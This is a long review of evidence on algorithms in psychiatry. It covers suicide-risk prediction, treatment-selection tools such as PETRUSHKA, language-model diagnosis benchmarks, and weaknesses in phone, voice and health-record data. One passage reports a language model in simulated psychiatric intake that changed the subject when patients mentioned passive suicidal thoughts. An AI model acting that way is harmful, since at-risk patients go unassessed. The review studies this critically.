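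*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of predicting suicide attempts among 1,818 adults seen by the psychiatric service in the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Before each patient left, the clinician in charge rated the chance of a suicide attempt within one month and within six months. The patient spent about 25 minutes on a tablet, answering questions about suicidal thoughts, trauma and past treatment and taking two reaction-time tests. A program computed a risk score from the patient's earlier health records. About 13% of patients attempted suicide within one month and 22% within six months. The table shows the AUC for each source of information and for combinations of them.

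| Source | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The health-records score did only slightly better than the clinicians, and the gap is within the margin of error. The patients' own answers gave a larger advantage, particularly over six months. Adding the clinician's opinion to those answers and the records made almost no difference. Patients may have entered things on the tablet that they did not tell the clinician. Nock and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed sensitive matters more readily to a computer.

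Two features of the design complicate the comparison. First, the researchers asked clinicians how likely an attempt was if the patient went untreated, but counted attempts among patients who may have been treated, so a clinician who recognised a serious danger and averted it would have looked mistaken. Second, and in the clinicians' favour, the researchers put all of the clinicians' answers into a machine-learning model, including their confidence and their view of the patient's recent suicidal thoughts, rather than using the risk rating alone. The study was also limited to a single hospital, and about a third of patients did not complete the six-month survey, though the researchers also searched medical records for attempts.

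Even the best model's predictions were far from certain. It placed 29% of the sample in its high-risk group, and 31% of those patients attempted suicide within a month. The group accounted for 65% of all attempts. The predictive value of 31% is much higher than in most other studies, largely because attempts were so common in this sample.

Other direct comparisons also tend to favour models over clinicians, though the clinical judgements they use vary in quality. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* compares a model with clinicians' checklist ratings at Barwon Health, an Australian service. Staff there filled in the checklist mainly to document, for legal purposes, that they had considered the patient's risk of suicide, so the ratings may not represent their best judgement.

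*Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz et al., 2026) compared a model with four standard screening questions in an emergency department of the Indian Health Service, which serves Native American communities. Of the 26,896 visits studied, the questions identified 18% of those followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days. The model identified 43% when it flagged the top 5% of scores, and 78% when it flagged the top quarter. Nobody who died by suicide had answered yes to any of the questions in the 90 days before their death. However, when the model flagged the top quarter, only 1.2% of the flagged visits were followed by an attempt or death. The model also had the advantage of using patients' earlier screening results.

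These results seem to conflict with Nock and colleagues' finding that patients' own answers were the best predictor. The findings probably differ because Nock and colleagues' patients completed a long questionnaire in private and a model combined their answers, while the patients here answered four quick questions that staff in a busy department sometimes asked aloud.

At the Mass General Brigham hospitals around Boston, researchers studied 89,957 patients whose clinicians had recorded a structured suicide assessment and then rated the risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the ratings were moderately predictive and that machine learning improved on them. This resembles Dawes's older finding that experts are better at identifying relevant information than at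 combining it. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (MGH Psychiatry News) suggests combining clinicians' assessments with models that use the rest of the health record.

### Whether a weak prediction is worth using

Many guidelines advise against sorting patients by risk. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England, and the Australian and New Zealand psychiatrists' college recommend against using risk categories to decide who gets care after self-harm. Under the NICE guideline, a mental health professional instead talks with each patient about why they harmed themselves and what they need, and makes sure they are offered that care. Spittal and colleagues see no reason to change this advice, and they oppose using the models to screen patients or ration treatment. They judge that the models fully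 meet only one of 12 accepted principles for a screening programme, namely that the epidemiology of the condition is adequately understood.

NHS England goes further in its guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, which calls sorting people into fixed low, medium and high risk categories "unacceptable", according to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*. One reason is that suicidal intent can appear within minutes. Another is that 80% of people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide had been judged low risk at their last appointment.

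The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose clinicians had rated 95% of all patients as low risk. The remaining 5% would then account for 20% of the deaths, and their death rate would be nearly five times that of the others. The ratings would therefore be informative even though most deaths occurred in the low-risk group. The figure does show that nobody should withhold care because of a low rating, whether a person or a program produced it.

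American policy is more favourable to screening. The Joint Commission requires the hospitals it accredits to screen at-risk patients with an evidence-based tool. But the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that reviews preventive care, has found too little evidence to say whether screening everyone helps.

Nock and colleagues object that guidelines encourage clinicians to judge risk by interview, even though clinicians' assessments in their study were not much better than chance. Even a weak model can improve on that. This is a good objection to using interviews to predict who will attempt suicide. It is a weaker objection to the NICE approach, in which the interview is meant to find out what would help, because none of these models estimates how a person would fare with and without a particular kind of help.

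Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics ask the wrong thing of the models. They would give clinicians a probability in place of a high or low category, and they think that critics pay too much attention to positive predictive value. How high a risk should be before anyone acts depends on what the action is. *Suicide prediction models* (2019), a review, similarly recommends judging a tool by its net benefit for a particular decision. In its usual form, the calculation is

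net benefit = (right flags − wrong flags × p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ number of people

Here p is the lowest risk that would justify the intervention. If a phone call is justified at a risk of 1% or more, p is 0.01, and each person wrongly flagged counts against the model 1/99 as much as each person rightly flagged counts for it. If detention would require a risk of at least 50%, p is 0.5 and the two count equally.

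The table applies this to the earlier group of 10,000 people with a 2% risk and shows the totals before the final division. The thresholds are only illustrations. Doing nothing scores zero.

| Lowest risk that justifies the intervention | Offer it to those flagged | Offer it to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (such as a phone call) | 95 | 101 |
| 5% (such as intensive follow-up) | 74 | −316 |
| 50% (such as detention) | −390 | −9,600 |

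A cheap and harmless intervention should go to everyone, so no model is needed. For a costly intervention, using the model to choose patients is better than treating everybody or nobody. Using it to decide whom to detain is worse than doing nothing. Similarly, Nock and colleagues consider safety planning and follow-up calls worthwhile even for their patients with the lowest scores, and would use the model to target hospital admission or intensive case management.

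Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model with 95% specificity needed a sensitivity of at least 17% to make a follow-up programme cost-effective, and at least 36% to make cognitive behavioural therapy cost-effective. The pooled models meet both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues object that most of the people who later harm themselves would fall below the cut-off and get nothing. That is a strong reason to offer the treatment to everyone if there is enough money. If a service can afford only a few places, it will leave out most of these people however it chooses, and the model should be compared with the clinician who would otherwise allocate the places.

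Net benefit in this form counts the people an intervention reaches, whether or not it helps them. *Suicide prediction models* concludes that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do harm. It adds that nobody can fairly assess the potential of better tools without more evidence about which preventive interventions work.

### What happens when clinicians see the score

In a trial at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, a risk alert led clinicians to ask more patients about suicide (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*). The clinics did not routinely ask, although some neurological conditions raise the risk of suicide. At check-in, the hospital's software estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. If it was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to either a pop-up that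 interrupted the clinician or a line of text in the patient's on-screen summary.

Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up and 4% of the 307 with the quieter alert. They documented an assessment in 22% of the pop-up visits and 4% of the others, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. So about half of the decisions to assess after a pop-up left no assessment in the notes. The trial shows that interrupting clinicians changes what they do. It can't show whether the model picked the right patients to flag, because it had no group without alerts and no group with alerts for randomly chosen patients.

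The trial could not show any effect on suicidal behaviour, because the records contained no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group during the next 30 days. The model had given these 561 patients an average risk of just over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts. Some may have gone unrecorded, for example if another hospital treated the patient. Screening is unlikely to have prevented them all, since it was rare among patients with the quieter alert, who had similar predicted risks. More probably, the model overestimated risk in these clinics. An earlier test of the model on live records had also found poor calibration, which improved after an adjustment.

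Evidence about suicide attempts comes mainly from REACH VET, a US programme for veterans. Each month, a coordinator at each facility receives a list of the 0.1% of patients the model has flagged and alerts their clinicians. The clinicians then review the treatment plan and contact the patient. By December 2018, staff were reaching about 61% of flagged patients.

People tend to enter the top 0.1% at a particularly bad time and many would improve anyway, so comparing patients before and after a flag is not enough. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) measured how much flagged patients changed over six months and subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off. They then made the same calculation for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and took the difference between the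 two periods.

The programme was associated with more completed appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans, which are written steps for a patient to follow in a crisis. The share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by an extra 5 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the extra fall was only 2 points before adjusting for age and sex. Patients were not randomly assigned to the programme, and the groups' trends already differed slightly before anyone was flagged.

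McCarthy and colleagues found no reduction in deaths over six months. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and also found none. They estimated that the suicide rate was 8% lower at two years, but the margin of error ran from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would have required about 1.4 million patients. Dent and colleagues suggest that the outreach may work less well for men and for people who use more lethal methods. Both groups are more common among people who die by suicide than among those who survive an attempt.

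The flagged patients account for less than 2% of suicides among patients in the veterans' service, so even perfectly effective outreach would reduce the total only slightly.

Researchers have therefore not shown that better prediction prevents suicides, and the evidence that it reduces attempts comes from one programme without randomisation. Any benefit in that programme may have come from the extra care. To show that the model contributed, researchers would have to give the same care to patients chosen by clinicians and see whether fewer of them benefited.

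A larger randomised trial covers behavioural health clinics in three American health systems. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) explains that clinics start using a risk model at different, randomly assigned times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Implementation of Suicide Risk Models in Health Systems*, lists 394,000 participants and a completion date of August 2025. The researchers have not yet reported whether clinics with the model saw fewer suicide attempts.

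## Do patients do better when an algorithm helps with diagnosis or treatment choice?

Clinicians who treat depression can choose from many drugs and therapies, and the first choice often fails. *Psychiatry in the age of AI* (Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports that in STAR*D, a large American study, only about 28% to 33% of patients reached remission on their first antidepressant. Several research groups have built software to improve that choice. Unlike the suicide models, this software has to estimate how much a patient's outcome would change with one treatment instead of another.

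### How a treatment recommender works

PETRUSHKA is a web tool from the University of Oxford that helps patients and clinicians choose an antidepressant. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe how it calculates its recommendations. A model trained on the records of 187,757 people in England who took fluoxetine predicts how severe the patient's depression would be after eight weeks on that drug. A second model, built from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants, estimates how much better or worse a similar patient would do on each of 15 other drugs. The tool adds the two figures:

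predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + expected difference between X and fluoxetine

Suppose a patient's predicted score on fluoxetine is 12, where a lower score means milder depression. If the trials suggest that similar patients score 1.5 points lower on drug B and 0.5 points higher on drug C, the predictions are 10.5 and 12.5. Drug B ranks first on symptoms, with an expected advantage of 2 points over drug C. (These numbers are invented.)

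The tool estimates the risk of stopping treatment in a similar way, but with odds. A patient with a 25% chance of stopping fluoxetine has odds of 1 to 3. If the trials give drug B an odds ratio of 0.8, the odds become 0.8 to 3, which is a 21% chance. The tool also predicts side effects, and the patient says which ones they most want to avoid. Symptoms, stopping and side effects each count for a third of a drug's overall score. According to the trial report quoted by the psychiatrist David Gratzer (2026), the patient and clinician then discuss the three best-scoring drugs.

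The health records influence the choice of drug less than one might expect from how many there are. In internal testing, the model's prediction for fluoxetine was wrong by about 4.6 points on average, but such an error shifts every drug's predicted score equally, so it doesn't change how the drugs rank on symptoms. That ranking comes from the much smaller set of trial participants. For stopping treatment and for each side effect, the tool applies the same odds ratios to everyone, so the drugs rank the same for every patient. The final ranking varies between patients mainly because the expected difference in symptoms depends on age, sex and type of symptoms, and because patients mind different side effects.

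Trials matter because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on a different drug. Health records show how people on each drug did, but their doctors chose those drugs for a reason. Suppose doctors often save mirtazapine for patients whom another drug has already failed to help. These patients may do worse than patients on sertraline even if mirtazapine was the better drug for them. Researchers can adjust for reasons that appear in the record, but not for something the doctor noticed and never wrote down. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets which drug.

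Correll (2026) is helping to develop a system that suggests treatments, and offers the weaker kind of evidence for it in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*. In data on 40,000 Mayo Clinic patients, outcomes were better for patients of clinicians whose past choices matched what the system now suggests. The system may have identified the better treatments, but clinicians who follow guidelines closely may also be more careful in other ways, or may have had patients who were easier to treat.

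For many patients, the expected difference between treatments is small. Wojnarowski, Simmonds-Buckley and Kellett found in *Predicting optimal treatment allocation for cognitive analytic-guided self-help versus cognitive behavioural-guided self-help* that matching patients to a therapy helped most when the model predicted a large difference between the two. When the model does not strongly favour either therapy, they would let the patient's preference decide.

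### Trials of matching in psychological therapy

The largest trial of algorithm-guided treatment took place in four NHS talking therapy services in northern England. Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 30 clinicians to use an algorithm or to follow the usual system, called stepped care (*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, 2021). Under stepped care, most patients start with up to eight half-hour sessions of supported self-help and move on to longer therapy if they don't improve. The algorithm used questionnaire scores, employment status and ethnicity to predict each patient's chance of recovery. It recommended up to 20 one-hour sessions from the start for patients with a poor outlook or certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Clinicians discussed the recommendation with the patient before deciding, and about 90% of decisions matched it.

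Of the patients who began with significant depression, 52.3% in the algorithm group recovered, compared with 45.1% in stepped care (odds ratio 1.40, confidence interval 1.04 to 1.87). That is about one extra recovery for every 14 patients, and care in the algorithm group cost about £105 more per patient. Recovery from anxiety did not clearly differ between the groups.

The trial gives good evidence that patients did better under the new system, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm matched them to the right treatment. The algorithm predicted only how patients would fare in general, and its makers assumed that those with the poorest outlook would gain most from intensive therapy. Among those patients, 39% recovered with the algorithm and 34% without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The clear gain was among the other patients, of whom 58% recovered with the algorithm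 and 48% without it. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may have come simply from giving more people intensive therapy, which 57% of the algorithm group received, compared with 29% of the stepped care group. The researchers also measured recovery at each patient's last session, which tended to come later in the algorithm group and gave those patients more time to improve. A fairer test of the matching would give both groups the same number of intensive places.

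In *Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual* (2021), Constantino, Boswell and colleagues tested matching patients to therapists rather than to treatments. At six community clinics in Cleveland, Ohio, they used the outcomes of at least 15 past patients per therapist to rate each therapist as effective, neutral or ineffective with each of 12 kinds of problem. Half of the new patients went to a therapist with a good record on their worst problems, and the clinics assigned the rest as usual.

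The matched patients improved faster. The effect size was 0.75 for symptoms and functioning overall, 0.50 for distress and 0.60 for the patient's worst problem. (By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.) These are large gains for a change that did not alter the therapy itself, though the analysis covered only 218 of the 288 patients randomised. According to *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy*, 206 of the 218 saw one of 40 therapists who could treat patients from either group, so the groups largely shared the same therapists. But a therapist who is good with many problems would still match more patients, which may explain some of the benefit.

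The matching rule was simple. Its strength was that it used therapists' results, which clinics rarely do when they assign patients. Even a clinician with good judgement usually doesn't know which colleague gets the best results with panic or with substance use when making a referral.

People who have used such tools seem to like them. In *Artificial Intelligence for Psychological Treatment Selection*, Lees (2026) interviewed seven patients and 12 clinicians from a trial of TherapyMatch-D, an algorithm that recommends a psychological treatment for depression. Those who had used the algorithm felt it improved decisions and made them more confident. Clinicians found it quick and easy to use and thought it could help them make decisions with patients. They also noted limits to where it applied, asked for a link to the health record, and wanted people to stay involved in the decisions. Patients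 in the algorithm group seemed to expect more from therapy than those in the comparison group.

The sample was small, and Jaime Delgadillo, who led the stepped care trial, co-supervised the research. Clinicians' confidence is also only weakly related to their accuracy, so feeling confident about a decision is poor evidence that it was right. Because hope can itself help people recover, a tool that raises patients' hopes might improve outcomes even if its recommendations were no better than chance.

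### Trials of help with choosing an antidepressant

In the AID-ME trial, the remission rate was much higher among patients whose clinicians used an algorithm, but the trial had very few patients. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, tested a system that showed clinicians each patient's chance of remission on ten drugs or drug combinations and gave advice from a treatment guideline at every visit. Clinicians in the comparison group had training in the same guideline and saw their patients' questionnaire scores. After up to 12 weeks, 12 of the 42 patients whose clinicians used the system were in remission (28.6%), compared with none of the 19 in the comparison group.

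The researchers had to stop early for lack of money, and many of them worked for or owned shares in Aifred Health, the company behind the system. They would have expected about 10% of the comparison group, or two people, to recover. If two had recovered, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. About two thirds of clinicians opened its predictions at the first visit. Hardly any did so later, which was by design, but many kept using the guideline advice. The model also tended to rank the same drug, escitalopram, first.

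PETRUSHKA has had a much larger trial. In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomised 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care. By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group. Symptoms did not differ between the groups at that point. At 24 weeks the PETRUSHKA group scored about two points lower on a 27-point depression scale, but that figure comes from only 258 people.

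The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) calls this the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool works in mental health. This leaves out the stepped care trial, published more than four years earlier. Cipriani and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, warning that the missing data and the lack of blinding limit the validity of the results.

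The benefit appeared in primary care, where 16% of patients with the tool stopped their first drug, compared with 28% without it. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. Gregory Simon, who wrote an editorial on the trial, suggests that psychiatrists have less to gain because they know the newer drugs better. This is plausible, but the trial had too few psychiatrists' patients to show it. Subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves 33 people. Five of the 15 with the tool stopped their first drug, as did 3 of the 18 without it.

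There are at least three possible reasons for the improvement in primary care. The algorithm may have matched patients to the right drugs. Patients may have stayed on treatment because somebody asked which side effects they could tolerate. Or the tool may have steered everyone towards drugs that most people tolerate better. It most often led to mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while doctors in usual care favoured sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. Andrea Cipriani acknowledges in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* that the trial cannot separate the effect of matching from that of asking patients what they want. The team is planning a double-blind trial to separate the two, a design it ruled out for the first trial because a placebo version of the tool would have given patients random recommendations. A comparison group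 whose doctors asked about preferences without using the algorithm would avoid that problem.

A busy family doctor may hardly need to know why the tool helps, since it takes three minutes and more patients stay on their treatment. But the reason matters a great deal when the tool recommends one drug and an experienced clinician prefers another. Deferring to the tool then makes sense only if it ranks the drugs better for this patient than the clinician does. These trials compared clinicians who had a tool with clinicians who did not, and did not examine who was right when tool and clinician disagreed.

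A biomarker trial came closer to isolating the effect of matching patients to a drug. Researchers tested 47 people with depression for markers thought to predict a response to either sertraline or bupropion, then randomly gave them the drug that fitted their marker or the one that did not. PsyPost's *Scientists are using biological markers to take the guesswork out* reports that neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew which drug they had received. UC Irvine's *A new era of precision depression treatment* reports a response rate nearly 67% higher among patients with a favourable marker profile than among those without one. That figure is very uncertain with so few patients, and it does not show how the markers would compare with a doctor's own choice.

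Another trial design compares an algorithm directly with clinicians. The protocol *Comparing clinical decision-making of AI technology to a multi-professional care team* randomly assigns patients to have either software or a team of professionals decide how much support they need. The options are online therapy alone, with a short call, or with medication. If one group did better, the trial would show whose decisions to prefer for this particular choice.

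### Language models and psychiatric diagnosis

Trials of treatment choice can count recoveries, but it is harder to tell whether a psychiatric diagnosis was correct. Diagnoses are easier to check in breast screening, because a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer and a missed one may become apparent before the next screening. The accuracy of both the software and the radiologists can therefore be measured. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

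No test comparable to a biopsy can confirm most psychiatric diagnoses, and Pierotti and Cremaschi (2026) note in *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* that a patient's account can fit several explanations. Studies of language models therefore compare the models' answers with the opinion of experts or of the patient's own doctor, which means a correct answer counts as an error when the expert or doctor is wrong.

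Early studies often used short written cases, which suit language models because someone has already selected the relevant facts. In one, ChatGPT-4 identified obsessive-compulsive disorder 96.1% of the time, compared with 81.5% for psychologists and 49.5% for primary care doctors. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and notes that most such research covers only one or a few disorders.

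*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three psychiatric interviews. Ten language models were given the transcripts, and 108 German clinicians, most still in training, watched the videos. Both groups rated each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess, and three expert trainers set the correct answers.

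OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate models, at 72% overall, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1. The last two columns come from a simulation in which two clinicians disagree about a symptom. They show how many percentage points accuracy rises if GPT-5.1 or a board-certified clinician decides, compared with picking one of the two answers at random.

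| Interview | Clinicians correct | GPT-5.1 correct | Gain if GPT-5.1 decides | Gain if a certified clinician decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% | 27 | 21 |
| Mania | 68% | 76% | 25 | 22 |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% | 11 | 18 |

GPT-5.1's lead over the average clinician was not statistically significant in any of the interviews, and the researchers picked it as the best of ten models on those same interviews. Still, it did this well using only the transcript. Clinicians often erred by giving a definite answer when the interview did not contain enough information, while GPT-5.1 tended to call a symptom impossible to assess when the experts thought it was absent. In the schizophrenia interview, it was wrong on all nine symptoms that depend on watching the patient, such as restlessness or a flat expression. Software that also analysed the video might do better.

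In practice, a clinician also has to decide what to ask. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared a language model with clinicians as they interviewed simulated patients. The model uncovered 88% of the symptoms and history written into the cases, more than the clinicians did. It also detected safety concerns more often, but explored them less than half as often as the clinicians did. In most of its interviews, the simulated patient mentioned passive thoughts of suicide, such as wishing to be dead, and the model changed the subject. A clinician reading its report would learn that the patient had these thoughts but not whether the patient had a plan.

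*MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, eight experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated consultations. On objective measures of clinical skill, the trainees scored on average 27 percentage points higher than the best specialised medical model, Baichuan-M2, and the experts scored 37 points higher. These gaps are for one specialised model, so the strongest general models could score higher. Assessors rated the best models above the experts for the appropriateness of their treatment (3.48 against 2.96) and the rigour of their diagnoses (3.14 against 2.54), but the experts were better at conducting the interview.

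Newer models have been tested in similar ways, but without clinicians for comparison. *DIPSY* (November 2026) had five models conduct simulated interviews, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The most accurate model reached the right diagnosis 76% of the time. Models with similar accuracy still differed, for example in the quality of their questions and in how much evidence they gathered before making a diagnosis. Developers are also trying to improve how models interview. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated encounters to diagnose accurately, communicate well and keep patients safe.

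Evidence from real psychiatric patients is more limited. Sun and colleagues gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese psychiatric centres, with the diagnosis removed. GPT-4.0, the most accurate, matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases. It did best with older adults and less well with adolescents. The researchers ran the models in January 2025, so current ones may well do better. A larger problem is that psychiatrists had interviewed the patients and written the notes, and the researchers scored the models against other doctors' diagnoses. The study therefore shows that a model can often reach the same diagnosis as a hospital's doctors from its psychiatrists' notes, but not that the model could have questioned the patients itself or that anyone would have received better treatment.

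In general medicine, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system called AMIE, which interviewed 100 real patients by text before their urgent care appointments. Supervisors watched in case they had to intervene, but they never did. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better because they talked to AMIE first.

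## What if the data behind a recommendation have not been validated?

Data can undermine a recommendation in four ways. A signal such as phone use may not measure what its developers think it measures. The diagnosis that a model learns to predict may be doubtful. Health records may reflect who received care more than who was ill. A clinic may use a model on patients unlike those in its training data. Each problem needs a different remedy, and even a very large dataset can have all four.

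### Mood inferred from phones and voices

Passive monitoring relies on a method researchers call digital phenotyping. Because no sensor records low mood, researchers record location, screen unlocks, steps, sleep or heart rate, and look for patterns that correlate with high scores on a depression questionnaire.

Small studies often report high accuracy. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies, one of which detected anxiety with 92% accuracy. But the median study had about 60 participants, 45% of the studies collected data for a week or less, and only one tested its model on an independent group.

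Accuracy tends to fall in larger and more varied groups. In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) trained a model on phone data from 650 people across the United States. Its AUC was 0.55, barely better than chance. They argue that the same behaviour means different things in different groups. For example, younger people use their phones more than older people, so a model that treats heavy use as a sign of depression may rank a healthy 20-year-old as higher risk than a depressed 70-year-old. In their data, the model ranked unemployed people without significant depression as higher risk than depressed people from other employment groups about 62% of the time. It seems to have detected unemployed people's routines at least as well as it detected depression.

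Gaps and errors in the data add to the problem. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, points out that data are missing more often for some social groups than for others. *Diagnostic digital phenotyping in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* warns that sensors' accuracy varies between devices and manufacturers, so if a patient gets a new watch, the difference in readings could be mistaken for a change in the patient.

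*PULSE* (2026), a paper on software for cancer survivors, describes a test of 18 algorithms on four collections of phone and wearable data. Many detected depression no better than chance in a collection they had not been trained on. Combining collections helped only sometimes. Models tailored to a single country can do much better.

Models tailored to one person may do better still. Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, found nine studies that followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks. Four reported accuracies between 81% and 91%, and personalised models were among the more accurate. These models compare people with their own past, which helps because heavy phone use is normal for one person and unusual for another. But they need weeks of data, so they can't help at a first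 appointment. A clinician who receives an alert most needs to know whether it signals worsening, relapse or recovery, and only one of the nine studies could tell these apart.

Better data are coming. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* describes a project that collected up to 12 months of phone and watch data from more than 4,000 people. Its first results cover participation and how symptoms changed over time, but do not yet show how well the sensor data predict symptoms.

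Even when a model is accurate, its sensor data may contribute little to that accuracy. *A review of the application of digital phenotyping* covers 14 studies of depression around childbirth. The studies with moderate to high accuracy often combined phone data with the women's background information and self-reported symptoms. Those self-reports may account for most of the accuracy, as they did when emergency patients in Boston answered questions on a tablet. To find out how much the phone data add, researchers have to compare the model's accuracy with and without them.

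Kintsugi, an American company, told the Food and Drug Administration that its software could detect signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech, and that it had tested the software against a structured clinical interview. The company has since closed and made its models public, so anyone can now use them on patients unlike those in that test. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* describes an earlier model that separated 44 depressed patients at a German hospital from 52 healthy people with an AUC of 0.93. That is easier than the task in a clinic, where most people are distressed and clinicians have to work out what is wrong with them.

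### Doubtful labels

A model learns to reproduce a label, the answer attached to each case in its training data. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on the choice of label. Researchers applied an existing voice model to recordings of pregnant women. Its AUC was 0.645 when judged against one depression questionnaire but 0.510, almost exactly chance, when judged against another using the same women and recordings. The first questionnaire concentrates on psychological symptoms, while the second also covers physical ones, which pregnancy can cause. Even the better result is weak, but a developer who reported only that one would have given a misleading impression of the model.

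Studies of phone data usually take their labels from questionnaires that participants fill in themselves, as *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* describes for depression. A model trained on these labels predicts how someone would answer the questionnaire. During an appointment, the clinician could give the patient the questionnaire instead, so the prediction is useful mainly between appointments or for people who stop replying.

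Other models learn from recorded diagnoses, which include clinicians' mistakes. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* (2024) cites research in which general practitioners failed to diagnose depression correctly in about half of cases. If those mistakes were random, a model trained on enough patients could still learn which signs go with depression, and might be more accurate than the doctors. Something similar happened when Goldberg's equations outperformed the psychologists they imitated. But if doctors regularly overlook depression in men, the model will learn to overlook it too. Testing it against the same doctors' diagnoses would then count each shared mistake as correct.

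Some experts worry that large datasets could make a doubtful diagnostic category look sound. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Research and Practice* (2025), Buhr, Fischer and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in psychiatry, computer science and philosophy in Germany. One, a philosopher and physician, feared that researchers would reduce illnesses to whatever is easy to measure, and that correlations in linked data would then seem to confirm conditions that may not exist. Morgado makes a related point about models that detect departures from the average. Someone who sleeps at odd hours and rarely goes out is statistically unusual, but may be a contented night worker. A clinician would need evidence of distress or impairment to call this a disorder, and the averages do not provide it.

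### Records of who received care

Many people who are ill never appear in psychiatric records. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, report that only about one in ten women with significant symptoms of depression around childbirth receives mental health care. A model trained on the records of women who received care would reflect an unusual minority of those with symptoms.

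The problem is worse when some groups are more likely than others to enter the records. Suppose two groups have the same true rate of self-harm, but hospital staff record 80% of cases in group A and only 40% in group B, perhaps because people in group B live further from a hospital.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who harm themselves | 100 | 100 |
| Cases in the records | 80 | 40 |
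| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Risk according to the model | 8% | 4% |

A model that reproduces the records perfectly predicts a risk of 8% for group A and 4% for group B. Both figures are too low, and group B appears to be at half the risk of group A. If a service offers follow-up to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%, and the model has no other information about these people, everyone in group A qualifies and nobody in group B does.

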